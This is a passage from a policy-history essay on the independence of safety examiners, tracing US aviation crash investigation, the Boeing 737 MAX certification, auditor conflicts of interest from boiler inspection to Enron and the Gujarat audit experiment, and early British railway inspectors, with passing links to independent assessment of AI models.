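The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Commerce Department to promote aviation, investigate crashes and publish their causes. At first the department's Aeronautics Branch released detailed reports. *The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000), a study of how the press changed crash policy, reports that pilots, manufacturers and airlines protested. The branch's head, William MacCracken, then replaced the reports with half-yearly statistics, which gave the share of accidents due to each cause but did not explain any particular crash.

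Senators began to object in September 1929, after an airliner crashed near Mount Taylor in New Mexico. The Secretary of Commerce admitted to a Senate committee that he had told an airline why its plane crashed, and a senator asked why he had not told the families of the dead. In January 1930 seven people died in a crash near an airport in Kansas City. The airline's employees destroyed the wreckage almost at once, with permission from a Commerce Department supervisor who explained, "We are trying to sell aviation to the public."

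The Commerce Department also had stronger arguments for keeping its crash findings confidential. Officials said that witnesses spoke more freely in confidence, and that lawyers would use published findings in lawsuits. One senator described a crash that nobody could explain until a friend of the dead pilot privately admitted that both men had been drunk. The department also acted on what it learned. After the Mount Taylor crash, for example, it had the route changed. In February 1930 the Attorney General decided that publishing accident statistics satisfied the law.

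The secrecy ended after Knute Rockne, Notre Dame's famous football coach, died in a crash in Kansas on 31 March 1931. The branch blamed a design flaw and banned the model from carrying passengers until the maker fixed the flaw, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Accident Investigation*. In 1934 Congress passed *An Act To amend the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, which let investigators hold public hearings and summon witnesses. The act also required the Secretary to publish the probable cause of any accident that killed or seriously injured someone, and barred anyone from using the report in a lawsuit.

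These were large improvements on two of the five tests, access to evidence and control of publication. But the department still had a duty to promote aviation. It also ran the radio beacons that guided pilots in bad weather, so it would sometimes have to investigate itself.

### The crash that killed Senator Cutting

On 6 May 1935, a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) airliner crashed near Atlanta, Missouri, killing Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico and four others. The Aeronautics Branch, by then called the Bureau of Air Commerce, put most of the blame on TWA. The Senate opened its own inquiry under Royal Copeland, who was also trying to get his drug bill through Congress.

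Time's *Safety Search* describes the hearings of February 1936. TWA's president, Jack Frye, testified that the Kansas City radio beam had been off while Cutting's plane was lost in fog. A Senate investigator said that the bureau blamed more than 80% of crashes on the weather or the crew. Jay Mount, who had been in charge of maintaining the airways, said he had found most of the system in deplorable condition and told his superior, Rex Martin. Mount said the bureau fired him for also telling the Senate. He added that Martin had threatened to have his character attacked, and Martin shouted that this was a lie.

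None of this proved that the bureau had caused the crash. Frye had an obvious interest in blaming the beacon, and weather and pilot error may well have caused most accidents. The committee even cleared the government employee who looked after the airway near the crash site. But the bureau had judged its own equipment, so nobody had a good reason to trust its verdict over the airline's.

The bureau's defence didn't help much. The bureau issued transport pilots' licences, and Time reported that it had sent a questionnaire to everyone who held one and produced a vote of confidence from more than 1,000 pilots.

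The Senate Commerce Committee's preliminary report, *Safety in the air* (1936), dealt largely with Cutting's death. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Congress eventually concluded that the department was reluctant to admit that its own rules and procedures might have contributed to accidents. Congress also thought the bureau worked too closely with airlines and manufacturers to be objective.

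Congress could have foreseen this conflict of interest in 1926. Britain had appointed an inspector of aircraft accidents in 1915, so there was already a precedent for a specialist investigator. But a possible conflict of interest is easy to dismiss while the officials seem honest. After 1935, senators could cite a colleague's death and a dispute over a beacon as evidence of the problem.

### Why Roosevelt abolished the Air Safety Board

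According to Harris, Roosevelt opposed a separate aviation authority as late as the summer of 1937 but changed his mind after a series of hearings. The Commerce Department resisted losing control. Time's *Civil Aeronautics Authority* (1938) reported that Senator Pat McCarran of Nevada wanted to keep aviation well out of the President's reach, while the administration argued that aviation was too important to national defence for that.

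The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 created the three-member Air Safety Board inside the new Civil Aeronautics Authority. Congress forbade the Authority to give the board's members other duties, but the board needed the Authority's request or approval to conduct wider safety studies. The board could only recommend changes. One of its first members, Tom Hardin, was vice-president of the airline pilots' union, according to Time. He was independent of the airlines, but his union's members had a stake in whether a report blamed the pilot.

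In March 1939 McCarran tried to protect the new arrangement by exempting the Authority from a bill that would let Roosevelt reorganise the government, but he lost by 38 votes to 41 (Voteview, 1939). The bill passed, and in April 1940 Roosevelt used it to propose abolishing the Air Safety Board and giving its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which would also write the safety rules.

Roosevelt's reasons were partly administrative. In *Message to Congress on Plan IV to Implement the Reorganization Act* (1940), he promised better coordination and savings. Opponents formed what they called a "lobby to save lives". In response, in *Statement on the Civil Aeronautics Authority Under the New Reorganization Plans* (1940), he complained of "friction" inside the Air Safety Board and said a five-month study had convinced him to act. His best argument was that the board could identify a danger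 but not order anyone to remove it, whereas the CAB could change a rule or suspend a certificate.

Roosevelt also insisted that investigation would stay independent, saying the CAB would "appoint and control its own personnel and submit its own budget". But the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. IV* (1940) put the CAB's budgeting and personnel work under the "direction and supervision" of the Secretary of Commerce, whose department had lost crash investigation in 1938. The plan described these as routine management functions and required the CAB to investigate independently of the Secretary, but it still gave the department some control over the CAB's money and staff.

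Pilots and airlines objected. The airlines had found the old arrangement strict but good, according to Time's *Confession*. They may have remembered that when the Commerce Department investigated itself, the airlines got the blame. McCarran led the opposition in the Senate. On 8 May 1940 the House voted 232 to 153 against the plan, according to Voteview's *76th Congress > House > Vote 144* (1940). Both chambers had to reject the plan to stop it, and six days later the Senate voted 46 to 34 against doing so, according to Voteview's *76th Congress > Senate > Vote 188* (1940). The board ceased to exist on 30 June.

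By early 1941 airlines had suffered four fatal accidents since the abolition, after 15 months without one, and the objectors thought this proved them right. But crashes were rare enough that four could have occurred by chance, and the first came only two months after the abolition. It is hard to see how losing three investigators could have caused accidents so quickly.

One of the four crashes is better evidence against the objectors. A United airliner hit a mountain near Salt Lake City in November 1940 after a radio beam failed. The CAB disclosed in its 120-page report that the beam had begun to fail three hours earlier, and that none of the four operators assigned to monitor it had noticed. One of them didn't know which part of the beam pilots used in bad weather. The CAB could therefore still embarrass the government, but a separate agency, the Civil Aeronautics Administration, ran the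 airways. The CAB's independence would face a harder test when a crash cast doubt on one of its own rules.

### A partial separation in 1958

That conflict lasted 18 years, and Congress ended it almost incidentally. After a series of midair collisions, Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958 to put military and civilian flights under one air traffic control system. The new agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), took over the CAB's power to write safety rules. The CAB kept accident investigation, so the investigator no longer wrote the rules it might have to criticise. But the CAB still regulated airlines' fares and routes and had a duty to encourage air transport.

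Congress reconsidered whether to keep crash investigation separate from the operating agencies in 1966, when it moved the FAA into the new Department of Transportation. The Senate Government Operations Committee (1966) listed this separation among the main issues in its hearings. Congress responded by creating the NTSB inside the department but separate from the FAA.

*Divided by Design* (Woolard, 2026), an undergraduate history thesis, calls this division of labour the "necessary precondition" for lasting improvements in airline safety. It describes a feedback loop in which independent investigators find faults and the FAA turns their findings into binding rules. That is how the system is supposed to work, but "necessary" is too strong, because flying was already becoming much safer when the government investigated itself. One of the Senate's investigators testified in 1936 that air transport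 was five times safer than in 1927, and gave the airlines most of the credit. The later reforms also coincided with the arrival of jets, so it is difficult to separate the effects of the two.

### The DC-10 cargo door

The NTSB's first years showed that a correct and prompt investigation does not always prevent the next crash. On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open over Windsor, Ontario. Its latches had not closed fully, although the door looked shut. As air rushed out of the cargo hold, the higher pressure in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down, damaging the control cables beneath it. The crew managed to land in Detroit, and everyone survived.

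Within a month the NTSB recommended to the FAA that the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, change the lock so that nobody could close the door without the latches fully engaged. It also recommended adding vents to the cabin floor so that the floor would survive if a door opened anyway. The FAA replied that adequate venting might not be feasible. Its head, John Shaffer, also made an agreement with Jackson McGowen, president of the McDonnell Douglas division that built the DC-10. The company would issue service bulletins, which airlines did not have to follow, and the FAA would not order the repair.

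On 3 March 1974 the same door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 after it left Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control and all 346 people aboard died. Factory records wrongly showed that workers had made one of the changes to the door. Washington Monthly later called this pattern of waiting for deaths before acting the "blood-on-the-runway" approach to safety.

More independence for the NTSB would probably not have saved the Turkish aircraft. The board was still inside the Transportation Department in 1972, yet it promptly recommended the right repairs. The failure was at the FAA, which had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Congress removed the duty to promote aviation only in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people. Roosevelt's complaint about the Air Safety Board also applied to the NTSB, which could identify a problem but could not order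 anyone to fix it.

### What full separation changed

Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation on 1 April 1975 because it saw weaknesses in the board's position there. The department ran and regulated parts of the transport system, and the NTSB explains that an accident could point to deficiencies in that system.

The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 changed the board's budget, staffing and reporting:

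- **Budget.** The board sends its budget request to Congress at the same time as it sends it to the President. No other official can demand to approve it first.
- **Staffing.** The board runs its own administration, and must have separately staffed offices for the different kinds of transport. Some of its five members must have expertise in accident investigation or transport safety.
- **Reporting.** The board also sends its legislative proposals and testimony straight to Congress. The Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any part of it.

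The FAA could reject the board's recommendations, but it had to do so publicly, which partly made up for the board's lack of power over it. The law also protected board members from dismissal without cause, although President Trump dismissed one of them, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

Congress still did not let the board write rules. If it had, the NTSB would have been investigating crashes that its own rules might have helped to cause, as the CAB did before 1958. A rulemaker also has to consider the cost of each rule, which the FAA weighs against the value of the lives it expects the rule to save. The board can leave that calculation to the FAA and recommend whatever it thinks would prevent the next accident. Its one direct power over the FAA is to hear appeals from pilots and others whom the agency has penalised or refused a certificate.

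Recipients eventually adopt most of the NTSB's recommendations. By August 2024 the agency had issued more than 15,500 and closed over 12,700 of them, and recipients had carried out 82% of the closed ones. Counting every open recommendation as a failure would lower that rate to about two thirds. Neither rate measures how often the FAA complies, because the recommendations went to more than 2,470 recipients in every kind of transport. The rates also don't measure how long compliance took, which mattered most for the DC-10.

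The board also depends on outside help, despite its legal independence. It has about 400 employees, roughly the same number as in 2001, when it investigated some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year as well as accidents in other kinds of transport. It therefore asks airlines, manufacturers and unions to supply technical experts for its investigations. It excludes lawyers and insurers, and its own staff write the analysis, but Boeing engineers routinely help to collect evidence about Boeing aircraft because they know the machines best.

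### Letting manufacturers certify their own aircraft

The reforms of 1938, 1967 and 1975 all concerned the people who investigate crashes. Certification, the approval of a new design before it carries passengers, moved toward greater reliance on people outside government. In 1926, the U.S. Congress had already let the Commerce Department accept reports from qualified employees of an aircraft's manufacturer. The 1938 act also let private inspectors' reports replace those of government officials for some maintenance work.

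The practical case for delegation is strong, because a modern airliner requires thousands of separate findings that a part or system meets the rules, and the manufacturer employs most of the people who understand the aircraft. For decades the FAA appointed individual company engineers to make these findings on its behalf. In 2005 it adopted Organization Designation Authorization, which let it delegate to a company as a whole. When Boeing began working under this system in 2009, it could choose the employees who acted for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the company's delegated unit, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

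In terms of the five tests, Boeing appointed and paid many of its own examiners and controlled most of the evidence. The FAA kept the final decision on the aircraft and could choose to check any piece of work itself, but it depended heavily on Boeing to know what was worth checking.

### What investigators found after the 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a sensor on the outside of the aircraft wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement.

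Boeing first designed MCAS to move the tail slightly. During development, the company let the software move the tail about four times as far and operate at lower speeds, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who were doing the FAA's work.

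In September 2020, the House Transportation Committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure, a delay that Boeing's engineers judged could be catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the simulator result, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

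These failures of delegation were serious, but other factors also contributed to the crashes. Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors behind the first crash, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor, poor maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decided how much training MAX pilots needed. The FAA had not delegated that decision, but its own staff lacked the facts because Boeing held them.

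The NTSB had no part in approving the Boeing 737 MAX, so as an independent crash investigator it could show what certification had missed only after people had died. Indonesia and Ethiopia, where the crashes happened, led the investigations, and the board assisted them. In September 2019 it made seven recommendations to the FAA, mainly about testing how pilots actually respond when several alarms sound at once.

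### The 2020 reform law and what followed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and assign FAA advisers to work with them. Managers who interfere with these employees' work for the FAA can face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs, and the FAA must check the assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates work on critical new features.

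Congress still allowed the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers. Ending this practice would have required the FAA to hire a large engineering staff, probably from the companies it regulates, and the agency would still have depended on those companies for information.

In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that made interference harder. The FAA can approve or reject the unit's employees, but Boeing pays them, and the panel found that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

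By then the weakness had appeared in manufacturing as well as design. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon, because workers at Boeing had removed four bolts and not replaced them. Nobody died. In 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and criticised the FAA for failing to deal with the company's repeated and well-documented lapses.

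In 2019 the FAA adopted a simpler remedy and had its own inspectors issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. It did the same for the larger Boeing 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue the certificates again, alternating weeks with the agency. The FAA said this would let its inspectors spend more time watching the production line. That is a reasonable use of scarce inspectors, provided they are allowed to stop the line when they find something wrong.

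## What changes when the examined firm stops choosing and paying its examiner

Boeing's control over the people who certified its aircraft was an extreme form of a common arrangement. Most private examiners work for the firm they examine, which picks them, pays them and can replace them the next year. This arrangement, called auditee-pays here, gives examiners a reason to be lenient. It can also delay public oversight, because private examiners often start work before public ones, and the industry can then argue that the private ones are enough.

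### Private boiler inspectors and the bill they opposed

By the early 1850s Britain had safety laws for steam engines on railways and passenger ships, but none for factory boilers. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives 486 recorded deaths from boiler explosions in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s, although steam use was also growing.

In January 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and 271 steam users formally established what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Members paid thirty shillings a year for each boiler, and the association's inspectors advised them. Fairbairn wanted safer boilers, but he also wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

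At first, the association lost nothing if a boiler it had inspected blew up. From 1859 it faced competition from companies that inspected boilers and insured them. Insurers have a better reason to be strict than hired certifiers, because an insurer that passes a bad boiler may have to pay for the explosion, while a certifier keeps its fee and risks mainly its reputation.

But an insurer has a financial reason to care only about the losses it covers. According to Bartrip, steam users often bought a token policy, perhaps for £100, to get a cheap inspection, and the insurer sometimes decided that such a small risk wasn't worth inspecting. The policies also didn't settle who would compensate injured workers and neighbours.

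In 1869 three members of Parliament introduced a bill for regular government inspection of boilers. Directors of one insurance company went to London in July to lobby against it, and the bill's sponsors withdrew it in August without a debate. Bartrip thinks pressure from the private inspection bodies was probably the reason. A parliamentary committee then studied the problem under a chairman who also sat on the Manchester association's committee. In 1871 the parliamentary committee rejected compulsory inspection, arguing that preventable explosions were too rare and that inspection would make owners feel less responsible. Boiler explosions killed 617 people between 1864 and 1874, according to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*.

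Private schemes can also weaken public demand for a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes (*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, 2017). Even modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. Fewer than half of the steam users Fairbairn invited joined his association, so it probably did more to stop the bill by lobbying than by reassuring the public.

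Germany's boiler inspectors have a better reputation. After a brewery explosion in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). It grew into TÜV, whose inspectors now cover products from cars to medical devices. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, the paper that recounts this history, cites TÜV as a model for setting up examiners before the first disaster, but TÜV's founders also acted after an explosion.

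William Merrill started a laboratory in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Fire insurers backed the laboratory, which was later called Underwriters Laboratories. The insurers had to pay for fire damage, so they wanted demanding tests. Manufacturers later paid the laboratory to test their products, which moved it towards a system where the examined firm pays its examiner. The laboratory still had reason to be strict, because manufacturers would not pay for a safety label that insurers had stopped trusting.

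### Company auditors before and after Enron

American company auditors had no such backer with money at risk. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling shares to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could require audited accounts every year.

Congress had considered giving the work to government auditors. At a hearing in 1933, a senator asked Arthur Carter, the representative of New York's accountants, who audited the auditors. "Our conscience," he replied. Congress left the job to private firms. The law guaranteed them business, but companies still chose and paid them, so they remained just as dependent on their clients.

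The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The fees gave Andersen a motive, though they don't prove what its accountants were thinking.

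In June 2002 WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen had also audited, admitted to a fraud of several billion dollars. The next month Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit body under the SEC. Accounting firms had previously reviewed one another's work. The board now decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work, and can investigate and fine them. Companies fund the board through a compulsory levy, so they cannot threaten to take their money elsewhere.

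Sarbanes-Oxley also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of outside directors. But the company still pays the auditor, and its directors can still choose another firm. The consulting ban would have removed at most $27 million of Andersen's income from Enron in 2000, leaving $25 million in audit fees that Andersen could lose by offending Enron.

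Three former SEC chairmen had supported a rule forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt it, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The four economists knew of no reform in any country that had fundamentally changed private auditors' incentives, so they tested one.

### The experiment in Gujarat

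In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to cause heavy pollution. Each plant hired a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimneys, and report to the state regulator. Among other safeguards, the court barred audit firms from examining the same plant for more than three years in a row and ruled that auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

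The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported some measurements they had not taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

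- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

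Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked readings at a sample of the plants still under the old system. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports under each system with second readings taken at the same plants soon afterwards.

Under the old system, 55.7% of the rechecked readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors' figures put another 28.8% within it. About 29% of the audit readings therefore falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced that share by 23.4 percentage points, or about 80%:

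23.4 ÷ 28.8 ≈ 0.81

About 5% of readings were still falsely compliant. These percentages are shares of individual pollutant readings, not of plants, so one plant could have both true and false readings.

The figures for particles in chimney smoke show how auditors had been cheating. Under the old system, only 7% of the readings they reported were above the limit, compared with 59% of the rechecks. They placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where only 19% of the rechecks fell. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' readings were still in that range, compared with 14% of the rechecks, so some auditors were probably still adjusting their results.

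Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant under the new system than at a plant under the old one. This is strong evidence that the new terms changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest firms.

Average pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) in a survey about six months after the last audits. That is a 28% drop, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

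The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time for readings more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time for readings just above it. Accurate audits therefore exposed moderate polluters to little risk of a severe penalty. The size of the estimated cut also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to between 0.11 and 0.14, though those plants had long records of violations and their readings were probably genuine.

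### Why nobody can credit one part of the package

Unlike the American steamboat law of 1852, the Gujarat experiment kept the test the same. Auditors under the existing and experimental systems were supposed to measure the same pollutants by the same methods. But the experiment ended the plants' choice of auditor, raised auditors' pay, and introduced rechecks and bonuses all at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

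Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part of the reform separately, and they thought some parts would fail alone. An auditor could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked the work. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in customers even with rechecks. Randomly assigning auditors would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

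The evidence suggests that checking mattered as well as independence. At plants under the new system, reported pollution had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. The researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonuses, so something else could have caused the jump, but the other plants had no similar jump.

The other clue is that audit firms whose work had recently been rechecked elsewhere also became more accurate at plants that still chose and paid them, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too. The evidence is tentative, but it suggests that rechecking can improve audits even when the examined firm pays. The five tests of independence miss this possibility because none of them covers whether anyone examines the examiner. Sarbanes-Oxley relied heavily on rechecking by creating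 a board to inspect auditors whom companies still pay.

The researchers also tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. In a larger group of plants, they raised the average from 1.39 to 3.14 inspections a year. Preliminary results appear in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer report on the project. The regulator issued more warnings, but pollution fell by only about 0.10 standard deviations, which could have been chance. The two estimates are too imprecise to show whether better audits work better than more inspections.

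Better audits were cheap. The longer report estimates that proper measurements and rechecks cost about $580 more per plant per year. Its estimate of the benefits is much larger, about $7,300 per plant, but too uncertain to rule out the possibility that society gained nothing overall.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A change in the bond market comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Investors used to pay the agencies for their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

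Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Using Moody's ratings of the same bonds as a benchmark allowed the researchers to remove changes that affected both agencies:

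effect = (S&P − Moody's, after 1974) − (S&P − Moody's, before 1974)

The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. That lowered the interest rate on a typical bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved its issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. One would expect this pattern if the new customers influenced the agency. Still, S&P switched only once, so some other change at the agency in 1974 could have contributed.

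Ratings can rise without becoming less accurate when issuers start paying for them. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that after rating agencies started charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that investors paid. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. One explanation is that a paying company shares more private information with the agency. If so, the earlier ratings may have been too low.

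The two studies are compatible, since a paying client can give an agency both better information and a reason to be generous. Jiang and colleagues provide good evidence that the payer affects the result, but they don't show that the result became less accurate. The Gujarat experiment is more persuasive on accuracy because someone returned to the plant and measured the pollution again.

Letting investors pay does not solve the problem either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Some investors may want generous ratings because a good rating makes risky bonds easier for them to hold. A reform that only changes which interested party pays may therefore replace one bias with another. The central fund in Gujarat avoided this because it had no stake in whether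 a plant passed.

### Where the reform may not transfer

The new system was easier to run in Gujarat partly because an auditor could measure a pollutant in a standard way, and someone else could repeat the measurement about ten days later. It is harder to recheck a judgement about a company's accounts, or the safety of an AI model when experts disagree about the test.

The region also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of fairly similar plants. Random assignment does little if only two examiners are competent. Where an examiner needs months to understand a firm, changing examiners every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such firms, which would still keep the firm from choosing its auditor but would give auditor and firm more time to become friendly.

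Reputation may protect some audits without any such reform, because a large institution with many clients can lose more from a scandal than from angering one client. The researchers thought the new system would be less useful for Gujarat's largest plants, partly because big, mostly non-profit institutions audit them. But Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it approved Enron's accounts, so reputation is not a reliable safeguard.

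The plants' response also depended on the regulator's power to punish them. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected utilities at about one in ten of the plants. An honest audit is unlikely to change a firm's behaviour if nobody acts on it. The experiment also lasted only two years, which may be too short for auditors, plants and recheckers to learn how to collude.

In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors to plants at random across the state, using software that leaves neither the auditor nor the regulator any choice. J-PAL reports that plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price. This is a reasonable compromise, because a plant that cannot choose its auditor or bargain over the fee has much less influence over the report.

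India's national rules of August 2025 are less consistent. One rule requires random assignment, but another lets auditors accept work directly from a project's owner (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). Auditors have the right to enter a site and collect evidence only when a government body assigns them. The rules leave the amount and payment of fees to later guidelines. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students in Law and Other Things, points out that the rules also don't require anyone to publish the audit reports. Unless the guidelines prevent it, an owner may still be able to choose and pay its auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment.

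## Cases in which oversight came early

Some dangerous technologies came under oversight early, a few of them before there was anything to sell. Britain had railway inspectors in 1840, ten years after its first intercity line opened, and an air accident inspector in 1915, before it had airlines. American biologists had safety rules for genetic engineering six years before the first genetically engineered medicine went on sale. British law began requiring licences for research on human embryos 13 years after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

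These cases show that oversight does not have to take decades. They are weaker evidence against the claim about independent examiners, because three of the four overseers either could give very few orders or belonged to the body that ran or paid for the technology.

### Railway inspectors with little power

Parliament regulated railways before there had been a great disaster. An act of August 1840 let the Board of Trade, the department responsible for commerce, appoint inspectors who could enter any railway at reasonable times and examine its track, stations and engines. The act barred anyone from serving as an inspector who had been a director of a railway company, or held a paid or trusted position in one, in the year before appointment.

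The railway inspectors were army officers from the Royal Engineers. Sainty (1974), in *Committee of the Privy Council for trade and plantations 1786-1870*, gives the first Inspector General's salary as £900, of which the Board of Trade paid £570 and the Ordnance, which supplied the army, paid the rest. No inspector depended on a railway for his income, but the Board always had few inspectors, with three for most of 1847 to 1867 and then four.

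The rule about past jobs did not stop officials from joining the industry later. Samuel Laing, the railway department's first law clerk, was running the London and Brighton company by 1848. Captain Henry Tyler, an inspector for 24 years, went on to lead the Grand Trunk Railway of Canada.

Hiring outsiders also had a drawback. In June 1846 Inspector General Charles Pasley approved a new line from Edinburgh to Berwick, and heavy rain that September put 19 miles of it out of use. Three years later another inspector refused to approve a bridge over the Trent because he distrusted its novel design. Leading civil engineers said he was wrong, and after critics threatened a parliamentary inquiry, the inspectorate approved the bridge without changes.

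At first the inspectors could only look and report. The *Railway Regulation Act, 1842*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, let the Board postpone the opening of a new line for up to a month if an inspector reported that it was too incomplete or badly staffed to be safe. The Board could postpone the opening again after each further inspection. A company that opened the line anyway owed £20 a day.

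Once trains were running, the Board could give orders on only a few matters, such as level-crossing gates. In 1856 a member of Parliament described a timetable in which a slow train left London at 8:00 and was due at Redhill at 8:45, while an express left ten minutes later on the same line and was due there at 8:44. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, records that on 27 June 1856 the minister, Robert Lowe, agreed that nobody could run such a service without a collision. He could only urge the companies to think about it. A member with long ties to one of the companies replied that the times were a printing error and that the company's staff held each train until a telegraph message confirmed that the line ahead was clear.

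Ministers defended the Board's lack of enforcement power on principle. In June 1867 a collision near Warrington killed eight people at a junction where Tyler had recommended changes after an accident in 1862. Asked whether the Board should be able to enforce such advice, the minister Stephen Cave said that this would shift responsibility from the company to the government. He added that a jury might one day convict managers of manslaughter for ignoring an inspector (Hansard for 18 July 1867). Tyler agreed with the policy. But Cave's argument depended on courts holding managers responsible, and Colonel William Yolland, who investigated the collision, pointed out that the only person facing trial was a signalman with 30 years' service.

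The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* let railway inspectors summon witnesses and demand documents. Inspectors had investigated accidents since 1840, but The National Archives' *Railway Inspectorate; RI Series Files* dates their statutory power to do so to this act. Parliament also repealed the section of the 1840 act that barred recent railway officers from becoming inspectors (Irish Statute Book). The 1871 act's section on appointments contained no such bar, and it forbade inspectors to exercise "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company". Seven years later, a speaker in the House of Lords complained that the Board of Trade could act only after an accident (Hansard, 27 June 1878).

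On 12 June 1889 a crowded excursion train stalled on a steep hill near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew divided the train, and the rear carriages rolled back into the next one, which had left Armagh 20 minutes after it. The line used a system that separated trains by time instead of distance. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), today's regulator, puts the deaths at 80, while Warburton's *The Railway Inspectorate* gives 78.

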